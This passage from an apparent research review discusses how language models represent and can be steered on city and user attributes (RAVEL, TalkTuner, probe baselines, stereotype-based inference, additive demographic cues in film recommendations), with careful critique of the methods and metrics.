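The multi-task objective clearly helps on cities. The DAS subspace for country changed the country in 83.8% of cases (Cause) but left the other attributes intact in only 30.1% (Iso). MDAS lowered Cause to 65.6% but raised Iso to 82.7%.

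Country and language were hard to separate, as were latitude and longitude. All five supervised methods had this difficulty, so it probably comes from the model more than from any single search procedure. MDAS kept leakage low for these attributes partly by making fewer changes. Its Cause scores for language, latitude and longitude were 51.7%, 47.6% and 46.0%, the lowest of the six city attributes. Language could, however, be separated from continent.

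The first pair may be hard to separate because the attributes are correlated in the world, since most countries have a dominant language. Correlation is a weaker explanation for latitude and longitude, which Huang and colleagues describe as the less correlated pair. Those two share a format, since both are numbers of similar size, and the model may also store a city's position as a single unit. Two user attributes could likewise be hard to separate even if they were unrelated in the population.

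Separation also depended on the layer. For the country attribute, MDAS found a subspace at layer 8 with a fairly high Cause score but an Iso score of only about 0.5. Iso rose to 0.8 by layer 16, halfway through the network. A method that fails to separate two attributes at one layer may therefore still separate them at a later one.

### Later results

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a broader mechanistic interpretability benchmark, includes RAVEL's country, continent and language attributes for cities and tests Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Half the prompts are about the attribute under intervention and half are about another, so the single accuracy score again has a baseline near 50%. The baseline can be higher when the two cities share a value, because the old and new answers are then the same.

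The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B at each method's best layer, together with two later methods.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| PCA | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Neuron mask | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Local regions | 82 | 63 | 67 |
| DAS trained with a nonlinearity | 89 | 79 | 79 |

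DAS again did best among the original methods, but it had the advantage of being trained on the benchmark's own metric. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. Country was the hardest attribute, and DAS scored only 11 points higher there than replacing the whole activation did.

The local-region method comes from *From Directions to Regions*. It models an activation in region $k$ as

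$$h = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's center, $W_k$ contains a few local directions, $z$ gives the position along them and $\epsilon$ is noise. The model learns regions and directions without labels, and a supervised mask then selects the pieces that control each attribute. On RAVEL's attributes this beat the neuron mask in five of six comparisons across the two models. On Gemma-2-2B it scored 85.7% for continent, against 84.2% for DAS, but trailed DAS by 7.7 points for country. The paper used validation data and lists slightly different baseline scores from those in MIB, so a gap of a point or two means little.

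An ablation on Gemma-2-2B helps to explain these results. When the mask could select only the centers, not the local directions, scores for the three city attributes stayed about the same (86% for continent, 59% for country and 64% for language). The region in which an activation lies seems to carry most of the information about these attributes.

The last row of the table comes from a 2025 competition based on MIB. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that adding a simple nonlinear function to DAS during training raised the country score from 64% to 79%. A version with a small neural network did about equally well. They warn that highly expressive methods can find variables that the model doesn't have. A search method that can compute a city's continent from other information in the activation can produce the right answer without locating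 anything the model uses. The gains therefore need further checks before they count as evidence of better separation in the model.

Sparse autoencoders now score much higher on RAVEL than in 2024, but part of the improvement may have little to do with what they learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a score of 0.717 for one set of autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B (Cause 0.698, Iso 0.736). These scores are not comparable with the original ones, because the model and the training differ. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders, which scored about 0.72 to 0.74, with versions in which some components kept their random initial values. A version with a random, frozen encoder scored 0.63, achieving more than half of the trained version's gain over the baseline of 0.5. A good RAVEL score therefore shows that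 an intervention is selective without showing that the autoencoder has discovered the model's own concepts.

### Leakage and legitimate inference

RAVEL's Iso score treats every change in another attribute as an error, even when the change follows logically. For example, when an intervention changes the country of Paris to Japan, RAVEL still counts "Europe" as the correct continent, although a city in Japan would be in Asia. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that country entails continent, and note that the benchmarks MQuAKE and RippleEdits cover such consequences, while RAVEL focuses on separation.

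The right standard depends on the purpose. Someone trying to locate the country in the network wants a subspace that can be changed without changing the continent, while someone correcting a mistaken belief would want the continent to change too. The success of MDAS suggests that by layer 16 the model stores country and continent separately enough for an intervention to make them inconsistent.

The consequences of changing a user attribute are usually probabilistic. Suppose a model correctly estimates the chance of a high income at 30% for users without a degree and 60% for users with one. A user has mentioned neither her education nor her income, and an engineer changes her inferred education from "no degree" to "degree". The model's estimate should rise from 30% to 60%, and it may reasonably recommend a more expensive laptop. If the estimate rises to 80%, 30 percentage points of the increase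 are legitimate inference and the other 20 are leakage.

Now suppose the user said at the start that her income is low. Her education is no longer needed to estimate it, so any rise in the estimate would be leakage. The correct side effects of the same intervention can therefore depend on the conversation, and a test with one fixed answer for "income" would be wrong in one of these two cases.

A high income is also evidence of a degree, so if the engineer is correcting the model's belief about income, its belief about education should change too. But education should stay fixed if she is asking how the model would treat the same person with a higher salary. Anyone reporting an Iso score for user attributes has to specify which of these cases it measures.

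A researcher could estimate how much change to expect by adding "I have a degree" to the conversation and measuring how far the model's answers about income shift. An intervention on education should shift them by about the same amount. A match would show that the intervention behaves like ordinary evidence, but the inference could still be inaccurate or unfair, since the sentence and the intervention may both activate a stereotype in the model.

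### From cities to users

Users suit the test better than cities do in one respect. Some of RAVEL's successful interventions result in impossible places, such as a Japanese city in Europe. Changing only a user's age, education or income usually results in someone who could exist, because most combinations of the three occur in real people.

The Nobel laureates are the entities in RAVEL most similar to users. On unseen laureates, MDAS changed the gender in 78.0% of cases and left other attributes intact in 93.4%. It changed the birth year in only 2.0%. Gender has few values and many examples of each, whereas a birth year is a fact the model must have memorized about a particular person. The attributes that researchers usually study in users, such as age group or education level, also have few values. But the model recalls a laureate's gender from a name it knows, while it has to infer a user's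 gender from scattered cues.

Those cues make it harder to choose where to intervene. RAVEL intervenes at the last token of an entity's name, where information about the entity tends to collect, but a user who never gives a name has no such token. DAS would have to search every layer and token position, which takes a lot of computation. *HyperDAS* (2025) tries to avoid this by training a second network to automate the search. Answers about users are also less definite. RAVEL can check "Asia" against known facts, but a model that is 60% sure a user has a degree may show it only in its choice of examples, so the test has to compare probabilities or longer responses. The same is true of experiments that measure leakage between user attributes.

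## Reading and setting user attributes: the TalkTuner dashboard

Chatbot users rarely give a name, so a researcher has to read their attributes from the whole conversation. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, did this for Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model whose activations have 5,120 dimensions, and showed the results to the users themselves. Their prototype, TalkTuner, puts a panel beside the chat window that displays what the model appears to have inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage that changes as the conversation goes on. Users can also override these inferences. If someone sets "male" to 100%, the chatbot rewrites its last answer as if for a man.

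### Conversations written to order

Chen and colleagues needed conversations labelled with facts about the user but found no suitable collection of real ones, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write both sides. In each prompt, they gave the imaginary user one attribute, such as being male, and requested a conversation that reflected it. This produced 13,900 conversations, averaging 7.5 turns each. They then checked the labels by having GPT-4 infer the attribute from each conversation.

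| Attribute | Groups | Conversations | GPT-4 agreed with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 4,000 | 88% |
| Gender | Male, female | 2,400 | 93% |
| Education | Some schooling, high school, college or more | 4,500 | Not reported |
| Socioeconomic status | Lower, middle, upper | 3,000 | 95% |

The paper gives no figure for education because GPT-4 could not determine a user's education level unless the user stated it. A non-binary category was dropped from the gender data after the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

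GPT-4 also checked the conversations for signs of attributes that the prompt had not assigned, such as wealth in the conversations of male users. It found them in at most 1.3% of conversations for any attribute. The figure for education, 0.7%, seems low, because the prompts defined "some schooling" as any level before high school, and most people at that stage are children.

### Two probes for each attribute

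Chen and colleagues fitted two linear probes for every group, differing only in the token they use. For the *reading probe*, they ended the conversation with the unfinished chatbot message "I think the age of this user is" and took the activation at its last token, where the model is about to name an age. For the *control probe*, they took the activation at the last token of the user's final message, where the model is about to answer a request. They fitted both on 80% of the conversations and measured accuracy on the rest.

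TalkTuner changed a user attribute by adding a probe's weight vector to the activations, with a strength of 8, in layers 20 to 29 at every token of the answer. For a fair comparison, steering with the reading probe moved the activations the same distance along that probe's vector.

| Attribute | Accuracy, reading probe | Accuracy, control probe | Steering success, reading probe | Steering success, control probe |
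|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The reading probes were slightly better at detecting every attribute, but the control probes were better at changing it. Galeone found a much more extreme gap between detection and control. Chen and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the gap in their results. The first is that the control probes were trained on activations from the model handling many different requests, whereas the reading probes were trained on a single artificial task. The second, suggested by a plot of the age data, is that steering along the reading vector pushes activations outside their range in ordinary conversations.

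### What the steering test measured

The success rates come from 30 questions per attribute, chosen because a good answer might depend on that attribute. One of the gender questions was "How should I style my hair for a formal event?" The model answered each question twice, steered towards a different group each time: older adults and adolescents, women and men, college graduates and people with some schooling, or high and low socioeconomic status. GPT-4 was then given both answers and chose the one more targeted to a named group. Guessing would be right half the time. The 93% for gender means GPT-4 chose correctly for 28 of the 30 questions.

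Steering changed more than the tone of the model's answers. When a user in Los Angeles asked how best to travel to Hawaii, the unsteered model suggested both direct and connecting flights. When steered towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights. A user's income might reasonably affect which flight a travel agent recommends, but this claim was false. In another test, the model recommended more expensive cars and New York apartments as steering towards high status grew stronger.

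The test resembles RAVEL's Cause score but has no counterpart to Iso, so a single vector that made the user seem older, richer and better educated could have passed three of the four tests. The test is also more lenient than Cause, since GPT-4 could succeed even if only one of the two answers had changed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the model represents the attributes independently. Their appendices include all 120 questions, the instructions to GPT-4 and sample answers, but no test of whether changing one attribute affects the others.

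Some of the sample answers suggest that this is a real possibility. When a user with "some schooling" asked about supply and demand, the model explained demand as "how many kids want to buy a new toy" and added emoji. An adult who left school early would probably find this insulting. The model may have represented the user as a child, which would make sense if the probe had learned childhood along with education. Steering towards high status also affected formality, changing the greeting to "Good day to you, sir/madam!" Individual answers can't show how common such side effects are.

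A proper test could use the same materials, applying each of the four kinds of steering to all 120 questions and having a judge rate every answer on all four attributes. Chen and colleagues reported only four of the sixteen resulting combinations, those in which the steered and rated attributes match. The other twelve would measure leakage, once legitimate inference is accounted for.

### Nineteen people use the dashboard

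Chen and colleagues tried TalkTuner on 19 people, most of them students or researchers. The participants asked for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, using a plain chatbot for one task, a read-only dashboard for another and the full dashboard for the third. After six turns, the display was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. (The researchers had not asked about socioeconomic status.)

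This figure is weak evidence of how well the probes distinguish real people, because the participants were so alike. All 19 had a degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. If the two participants over 35 were under 65, a display that always showed "adult", "college" and "female" would have been right about 86% of the time.

Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. One woman told the chatbot "I don't own any dresses", and the display then showed her as a man with some schooling. Another woman got the same result after asking for camping ideas. The education reading was also wrong in both cases, for unclear reasons. Chen and colleagues note that the sample is too small to establish a difference in accuracy between men and women. Still, the examples look like stereotyping.

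Even when the dashboard was wrong about a user, its reading could match the chatbot's behavior. One man noticed that the dashboard showed him as female while the chatbot was recommending dresses. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases. They are anecdotal, but they matter because nobody was steering the model in those conversations.

Nearly half the participants used the controls to find biased answers. When one user lowered the setting for his socioeconomic status, the chatbot shortened a ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers with gender set to male than with it set to female. Another participant, a woman, found the answers better after she set her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer "didn't actually match my profile". Participants generally trusted the chatbot more when its assumptions about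 them were correct, but evidence of stereotyping often reduced that trust.

On a seven-point scale, participants rated their desire to see the display in future at 6.1 on average and their desire for the controls at 6.0. Seven still raised privacy concerns, and five said the inferences were uncomfortable to see. The participants were choosing between a visible user model and a hidden one. One said that if the model was always there, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

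### How much the wording gives away

Accuracies of 94% to 98% seem to show that Llama-2-Chat builds a detailed picture of its user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, objects that a probe's score means little until we know how well a simple method could do without the model. He proposes comparing it with two reference points. Let $T$ be the attribute, $I$ the full input and $O$ some limited description of that input, such as counts of its words. The *floor* and the *ceiling* are the shares of the variance in $T$ that the best possible predictor could explain from $O$ and from $I$:

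$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

The difference between them is the *headroom*, the range in which a probe could show that the model has worked out something beyond $O$. If a probe on the activations $H$ explains a share $R_H^2$, the fraction of the headroom it recovers is

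$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}.$$

For attributes with a few categories, Garg uses accuracy in place of explained variance and sets the ceiling to 1.

He estimated the floor for TalkTuner by training ordinary classifiers on the same synthetic conversations, using only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of characters, with no language model. The classifiers' accuracy was 0.98 for age, the same as the reading probe's. For gender, the classifiers scored 0.92 and the reading probe 0.94. The corresponding scores were 0.97 and 0.96 for education, and 0.96 and 0.97 for socioeconomic status. For all four attributes, the reading probe's accuracy fell within the floor's 95% confidence interval, and the control probe's accuracy fell below the floor's point estimate.

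For gender, the rounded figures give

$$U_H = \frac{0.94 - 0.92}{1 - 0.92} = 0.25.$$

The gender floor leaves so little room for higher accuracy that this value of $U_H$ is almost meaningless. The floor's confidence interval runs from 0.89 to 0.94, which would put $U_H$ anywhere from 0.45 to 0. Garg therefore relies on comparing the accuracies directly.

Using only the user's side of the conversation, the classifiers reached accuracies of 0.91 to 0.98, so the cues are in what the imaginary users wrote. When Garg trained the classifiers on the GPT-3.5 conversations and tested them on the Llama-2-Chat ones, accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. He attributes the drop partly to differences in the two models' writing styles. That explanation is doubtful for gender, because a classifier both trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat conversations reached only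 0.77. Those conversations may contain weaker cues to gender.

Chen and colleagues had anticipated a version of this objection. Their probes became more accurate in deeper layers, which suggested to them that the probes were not just picking up the raw text. But a transformer's layers also copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Information about words that hint at the user's age could therefore accumulate at the last token without the model combining it into an estimate of that age.

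Some probes do pass Garg's test. In the Othello network described earlier, a classifier based on who had placed each disc, ignoring the flips, scored 0.81 at telling "my stone" from "your stone". The linear probe scored 0.99, which is 92% of the headroom. For user attributes, the conversations were written to reveal them, so the probes' accuracies neither establish nor refute that the model has a user model. Settling the question would require data in which the wording does not reveal the attributes.

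One way to get such data is to train a probe on one kind of text and test it on another. Garg did this with published probes that detect whether a statement is true, and compared them with a wording classifier. After training on comparisons of numbers, the probes scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, while the wording classifier scored 0.49, which is about chance. Chen and colleagues ran a similar transfer test for gender by applying their probes to comments by 3,044 Reddit users. The reading probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and the control probe 0.70, where chance is 0.50. These results are more persuasive than the synthetic ones, but neither paper reports how a wording classifier trained on the synthetic conversations would do on the same comments.

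Garg says that his framework does not test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. The steering results are separate evidence on this question, because adding the control vector changed the chatbot's answers in the expected direction. A word-frequency classifier can predict that a user is rich, but it has no effect on the chatbot's answers.

The vector may have changed the model's estimate of the user, or it may merely have encouraged the language such users tend to receive. A vector that promoted words like "luxury" and "exquisite" could produce the expected answer about cars. It would not so easily explain the missing flights to Hawaii or the shorter holiday in the Maldives, which suggest a change in the model's estimate of what suited the user. However, these examples are few, and they do not show that the change was confined to one attribute.

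### Stereotypes in newer models

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, criticize the TalkTuner data for a related reason. Its imaginary users revealed themselves mainly through stereotypes, so the data could not separate the effects of stereotypes from those of stated facts. The researchers built 14,000 conversations from templates that varied the two separately. Each user first introduced themselves, with or without a demographic fact ("I'm a 16-year-old"), then made six rounds of requests about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The items were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically linked to a group, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men.

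Neplenbroek and colleagues studied age, gender, race and socioeconomic status in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They fitted their probes only on the introductions, with an extra class for "no information", and used the same unfinished sentence as TalkTuner's reading probes. They also recorded which group was the model's most likely next word after that sentence, and whether its answers to users' questions mentioned a group.

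The models mostly retained facts that users had stated. After six neutral rounds, Llama's probes were still right in at least 91% of conversations for every attribute, and Gemma's in at least 87%. OLMo's gender probe fell to 44%, but the stated gender was still the most likely completion in 90% of conversations, so OLMo had probably kept the information in a form that the probe could no longer detect. A model could also retain a fact without reporting it. By the end, Gemma never correctly named the user's socioeconomic status when asked, although its probe was right 99.8% of the time.

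When users had stated nothing about themselves, stereotypical topics changed the probe's predictions. The table shows how often the probe predicted the stereotyped group after six neutral rounds of conversation and after six stereotypical ones.

| Stereotyped group | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7% → 99% | 0% → 25% | 0% → 0% |
| Hispanic | 0% → 89% | 0% → 54% | 0% → 5% |
| Women | 36% → 93% | 0% → 20% | 0% → 0% |
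| Men | 61% → 72% | 0% → 11% | 2% → 11% |

Gemma's probe had clearly become unreliable by the sixth round, since it assigned a gender in almost every neutral conversation and classified every neutral user as a child. A probe trained on stated facts can also fail on natural conversations. But Gemma's most likely completions shifted in the same direction as the probe's classifications. "Asian" was the most likely completion in 1% of neutral conversations and 98% of stereotypical ones.

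These results partly avoid Garg's objection, because someone who had seen only the introductions would not know what miso soup implies. The wording may still contribute, since the conversations include the model's replies. A probe might respond to the word "Asian" in a reply that recommends other Asian dishes, even if the model had inferred nothing about the user.

The effect on answers was smaller but present for some groups. The models almost never named the stereotyped group when asked a direct question such as "What is my race?" The effect was clearer with less direct questions, such as which authors share the user's ethnic background. Llama mentioned Hispanic people in 34% of its answers to such questions after stereotypically Hispanic topics, and in none after neutral topics.

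In the hardest test, users stated one identity and then discussed topics associated with another. When white users discussed stereotypically Asian topics, Gemma's probe classified them as Asian in 68% of conversations and as white in 32%. Llama's probes were more stable for race but misclassified gender in up to 39% of conversations. A hobby can be weak evidence of a user's gender, but it should not change the estimate once the user has stated their gender. By that standard, the conversation topic has too much influence on the probes' estimates of identity.

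Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct this by steering along the probe weights. By their measures, steering towards the stated group worked well. The group became the most likely completion in more than 77% of conversations, and in all conversations for many groups. Answers also mentioned it more often. These measures are lenient, because a vector that only promoted the group's name would meet them. At high steering strengths, Gemma's answers broke down until they contained only the user's group.

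For users who had stated no attributes, steering towards "no information" mostly failed. It lowered the likelihood of the stereotyped group for some attributes, but answers to indirect questions generally mentioned that group more often. This may be because the probe learned the "no information" class from bare greetings such as "Hello". Its direction may represent a short, impersonal introduction without counteracting an inference the model later makes from the user's hobbies. Stopping a chatbot from guessing a user's gender would need a different intervention from correcting the guess.

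## Several demographic cues at once: film recommendations

The experiments on TalkTuner and on stereotypical topics dealt with one attribute at a time, but real conversations often contain cues to several. A user might mention a Kwanzaa celebration and also write in teenage slang. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured how such cues change a model's activations and compared the effect of two cues together with the sum of their separate effects. They then tried to remove one cue's influence on film recommendations without changing the other's.

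### Matched dialogues

GPT-4o wrote the dialogues, using the types of stereotypical cue that Neplenbroek and colleagues collected, such as foods, hobbies and cultural references. For each of 50 scenarios, it wrote several versions of the same five-round conversation. In a cued version, each user turn contained one cue to a single group. In the neutral version, fillers unrelated to any group replaced the cues, but the chatbot's topics stayed the same. Every conversation ended with the same request for five films. The cues pointed to nine groups: Black, Asian and White users; men and women; and children, adolescents, adults and older adults.

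Yan and colleagues ran these conversations through Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models always output the most likely next token, so random sampling cannot explain a difference between two lists.

The experiments with two attributes used four rounds, with two cues for each attribute. Four race cues might affect a model more than two, so a fair comparison has to keep the number of cues per attribute the same. Each mixed conversation therefore had two *dose-matched* controls. For a conversation with race and gender cues, for example, one control kept the two race cues and replaced the gender cues with fillers, and the other did the reverse.

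The researchers compared the resulting lists using two measures. For *semantic distance*, they combined the plot summaries of the five films in each list, converted them to a vector with a sentence-embedding model, and took one minus the cosine between the cued and neutral vectors. This measures how far the recommendations moved but not in which direction. The *content alignment ratio* is the share of the five films that GPT-4o associated with the cued group. The researchers subtracted the same share for the neutral list, so a change of 0.2 corresponds to one film. For Black users, the films defined as associated with the group included *Black Panther*, *Moonlight*, and films by Spike Lee and Jordan Peele.

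One of the researchers relabelled 90 of the films without seeing GPT-4o's answers. Their labels matched GPT-4o's 93% of the time for race, 83% for gender and 63% for age, so the results for age are the least reliable.

### Activation differences and recommendations

Let $A_L(C, x)$ be the activation at layer $L$ on the last token of the film request $x$, after conversation $C$. The *activation contrast* is the difference that the cues make:

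$$\Delta A_L = A_L(C_{\text{cue}}, x) - A_L(C_{\text{neutral}}, x).$$

Yan and colleagues divided its length by the length of the activation for the request alone, which makes layers of different scale comparable:

$$s = \frac{\lVert \Delta A_L \rVert}{\lVert A_L(x) \rVert}.$$

They chose the layers using an interchange intervention on the whole activation. While a model processed the neutral conversation, they replaced the last token's activation at one layer with its value from the cued conversation. They then measured how much of the difference in next-token probabilities the replacement reproduced, and averaged $s$ over the ten layers with the largest effect.

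Black cues and child cues significantly changed all five models' recommendations, while White cues had no significant effect on any model. The number of groups with a significant effect ranged from four of nine on Qwen3-8B to seven on Llama, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, without correction for multiple tests.

Where the effect was strong, dialogues with larger contrasts also had larger changes in the recommendations. For Black cues, the correlation across the 50 dialogues ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 for semantic distance and from 0.72 to 0.85 for identity-associated films. For child cues, the ranges were 0.39 to 0.71 and 0.48 to 0.80. The highest correlation was 0.87, for semantic distance with Asian cues on Llama, where contrast size accounted for about three quarters of the variance.

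For White cues, the correlation with semantic distance never exceeded 0.34, and four models produced too few changes in White-associated films to calculate a correlation with them. Adult cues changed the recommendations of Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 even though the correlations for both measures lay between −0.02 and 0.06. Mistral's contrast for male cues correlated with semantic distance (0.37) but not with male-associated films (−0.16). The results also varied with the type of recommendation. Llama's contrast for female cues correlated much more with female-associated films (0.66) than with female-associated books (0.17) or articles (−0.10).

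These correlations show that when the cues change the activation more, the answer usually changes more. That would probably be true of many changes to a conversation, including ones unrelated to the user. A large activation difference also doesn't guarantee successful steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the two across 50 behaviors.

### Adding two cues inside the model

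For a mixed conversation, let $v_{AB}$ be the activation contrast with both cues present, and let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the contrasts for its two dose-matched controls. If the cues acted separately, $v_{AB}$ would equal $v_A + v_B$. Yan and colleagues looked for the weights that came closest to reproducing the mixed contrast in each dialogue and layer:

$$v_{AB} \approx \alpha v_A + \beta v_B.$$

They measured the fit by

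$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\lVert v_{AB} - (\alpha v_A + \beta v_B) \rVert}{\lVert v_{AB} \rVert},$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 if the two vectors explain nothing.

For race and gender on Llama, the mean weights were 0.84 and 0.80, so each cue contributed somewhat less than it did alone. The average fit over all five models and three pairs of attributes was 0.646, compared with 0.443 for the better of the two single vectors. A fit of 0.646 means an error of about 35% in length, or about 13% in squared length, the usual measure of unexplained variance. The two vectors together therefore explain roughly 87% of the variance, and the better one alone explains roughly 69%.

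Adding a vector to a least-squares fit can never make it worse, so the better fit with two vectors in all 6,185 cases is not evidence in itself. The size of the improvement is more informative, since an unrelated vector in thousands of dimensions would add almost nothing. The three contrasts also resemble one another partly because all of them subtract the same neutral activation. If the four activations differed only by independent random variation of equal size, this shared term would produce a fit of about 0.18 with two vectors and 0.13 with one. The observed fits are far higher, so the mixed activation contains information from both sets of cues.

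It is less clear how much of that information is about race or gender in general. When the researchers replaced $v_A$ and $v_B$ with vectors from another dialogue about the same two groups, the average fit fell from 0.646 to 0.095, so most of the additive structure is specific to each dialogue. A mixed conversation repeats the cue phrases of its controls, so the good fit may mean only that the effects of those phrases interfere little with one another.

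Other evidence also suggests that cues to the same group are not interchangeable. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements as signals of race in requests for medical, salary and legal advice, and calculated how much each cue changed the model's answer to each prompt. These changes depended more on how users revealed their race than on which race it was. Changes for Black and White users under the same type of cue had a correlation of 0.98, while changes for the same racial group under different types of cue had an average correlation of 0.66.

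Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on averaged directions in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, with an intermediate result. They used fictional characters with high combined scores to extract steering directions for combinations of personality tendencies, such as generating possibilities while checking their logic. They then tried to rebuild each joint direction from the directions for the two separate tendencies. For their twelve combinations, the matching pair did better than unrelated pairs but left substantial parts of the joint directions unexplained.

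### Two cues in the recommendations

Some cues interacted, so their combined effect on the recommendations differed from the sum of their separate effects. The table gives Llama's results for race and gender. Each figure is the change from the neutral list in the share of films with any race label or any gender label.

| Race cues | Race-labelled films, with female cues | Race-labelled films, with male cues | Gender-labelled films, with female cues | Gender-labelled films, with male cues |
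|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.048 | −0.092 | +0.080 | +0.116 |
| Black | +0.216 | +0.004 | +0.028 | +0.140 |
| Asian | +0.120 | −0.012 | +0.144 | +0.112 |

With female cues, changing the race cues from White to Black raised the share of race-labelled films by $0.216 + 0.048 = 0.264$. With male cues, the same change raised it by $0.004 + 0.092 = 0.096$. The difference between these two effects, 0.168, is the interaction. Gender-labelled films were also unusually rare for Black women. The race and gender cues may compete partly because each list has only five films, so a film chosen for one cue leaves less room for the other. In five of the six combinations, conversations that produced more race-labelled films tended to produce fewer gender-labelled ones.

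Such interactions were uncommon. Only 12 of 405 tested contrasts remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and none were on Mistral or Qwen3-8B.

In the main behavioral result, the semantic distance for two cues together was 28% to 38% less than the sum of the distances for each cue alone on Llama, Mistral and Qwen3-8B. Yan and colleagues contrast this with the activations, which were largely additive. They leave open whether the shortfall comes from the part of the mixed contrast that $v_A$ and $v_B$ don't explain, from how later layers turn activations into recommendations, or from both. They also caution that the internal and behavioral measures are not directly comparable.

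This caution is important because the distance for two cues together can be less than the sum of their separate distances, even when the underlying effects add perfectly. Any rewording of a conversation may slightly change a list of five films. Suppose rewording alone produces a distance of 0.10 and each cue adds another 0.10. Each cue alone then gives 0.20, and the two together give 0.30. This is 25% below 0.40, the sum of the two single-cue distances, because that sum counts the effect of rewording twice.

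Geometry can produce the same result. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, give an example in which a model attributes 3 more points of anxiety to women and 4 more points of depression to Muslims. If these effects add, a Muslim woman is 5 points from the reference, because the two changes are at right angles. That is 29% less than $3 + 4$, even with no interaction. Cosine distance can also fall short of the sum, because it levels off as changes become large. Two changes that are each as long as the original vector, and perpendicular to it and to each other, produce distances of 0.29 separately and 0.42 together, a shortfall of 28%.

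Rahul and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the effects as vectors before measuring any distance. They audited 13 open models, which rated Indian personas with known identities. On average, only 3.0% of 738 combinations of two attributes differed significantly from the additive prediction.

The film labels don't have this problem either, since they are shares that can be added and subtracted. Write $M$ for the share of films with a race label (for instance) when both cues are present, $P_A$ and $P_B$ for the shares with one cue, and $N$ for the neutral share. If the cues' effects add, then

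$$M - P_A - P_B + N = 0.$$

For the first attribute in each pair, this quantity averaged −0.0007, and none of the 90 individual tests remained significant after correction. Films labeled with both attributes were rarer than independence would predict in 86 of 130 comparisons, so some compression remains. But the shortfall of 28% to 38% concerns semantic distance and is weak evidence that models combine identities differently in their activations than in their answers.

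There is stronger evidence of lost identities in simulated surveys. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, had eight models answer American survey questions as members of stated groups. They fitted the same kind of weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to the errors in the simulated answers. The median total weight was 0.98, most of it on one feature, as if a persona described as Black and Republican had only one of those identities. When they fitted the weights to real respondents' differences from the general population, the median total was 1.83. The total for Llama's activations in the film study is $0.84 + 0.80 = 1.64$. Models might therefore encode both identities and lose one while producing an answer, but nobody has measured both stages on the same task. The studies also differ in that the model imitates the persona in the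 survey, whereas in the film study it is talking to the person described.

A model's internal activations can also differ when its outputs are similar. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found that racially associated names changed a model's activations but not its mortgage approvals. Adding the activation differences back at sensitive layers could reverse its decisions.

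### Removal and reversal

To remove a cue's influence, Yan and colleagues averaged the single-cue contrasts for an attribute over many dialogues. They subtracted the part that lay along the other attribute's direction and scaled the result to length 1. Since most of the contrast is specific to one dialogue, averaging keeps only the smaller part that dialogues share. They then changed the activations in two to six layers while the model generated its recommendations:

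$$h' = (I - \alpha\,\hat v \hat v^\top)\,h.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the intervention and has nothing to do with the weight in the composition test. The reading along $\hat v$ becomes

$$\hat v \cdot h' = (1 - \alpha)\,(\hat v \cdot h).$$

At strength 1, this is ordinary directional ablation. *ORBIT* (2026) describes the operation as a rotation that leaves the activation at a right angle to the direction. Yan and colleagues tried strengths from 0.5 to 5, and the reading changes sign at strengths above 1. Suppose the reading is 3 in a cued conversation and 2 in the neutral one.

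| Strength | Cued reading | Neutral reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| 5 | −12 | −8 | −4 |

At strength 5, every reading becomes −4 times its original value, so the difference between the cued and neutral conversations reverses direction and becomes four times as large. A probe along $\hat v$ could distinguish them more easily than before. Even strength 1 doesn't restore the neutral state in this example, since it sets the reading to 0 instead of 2.

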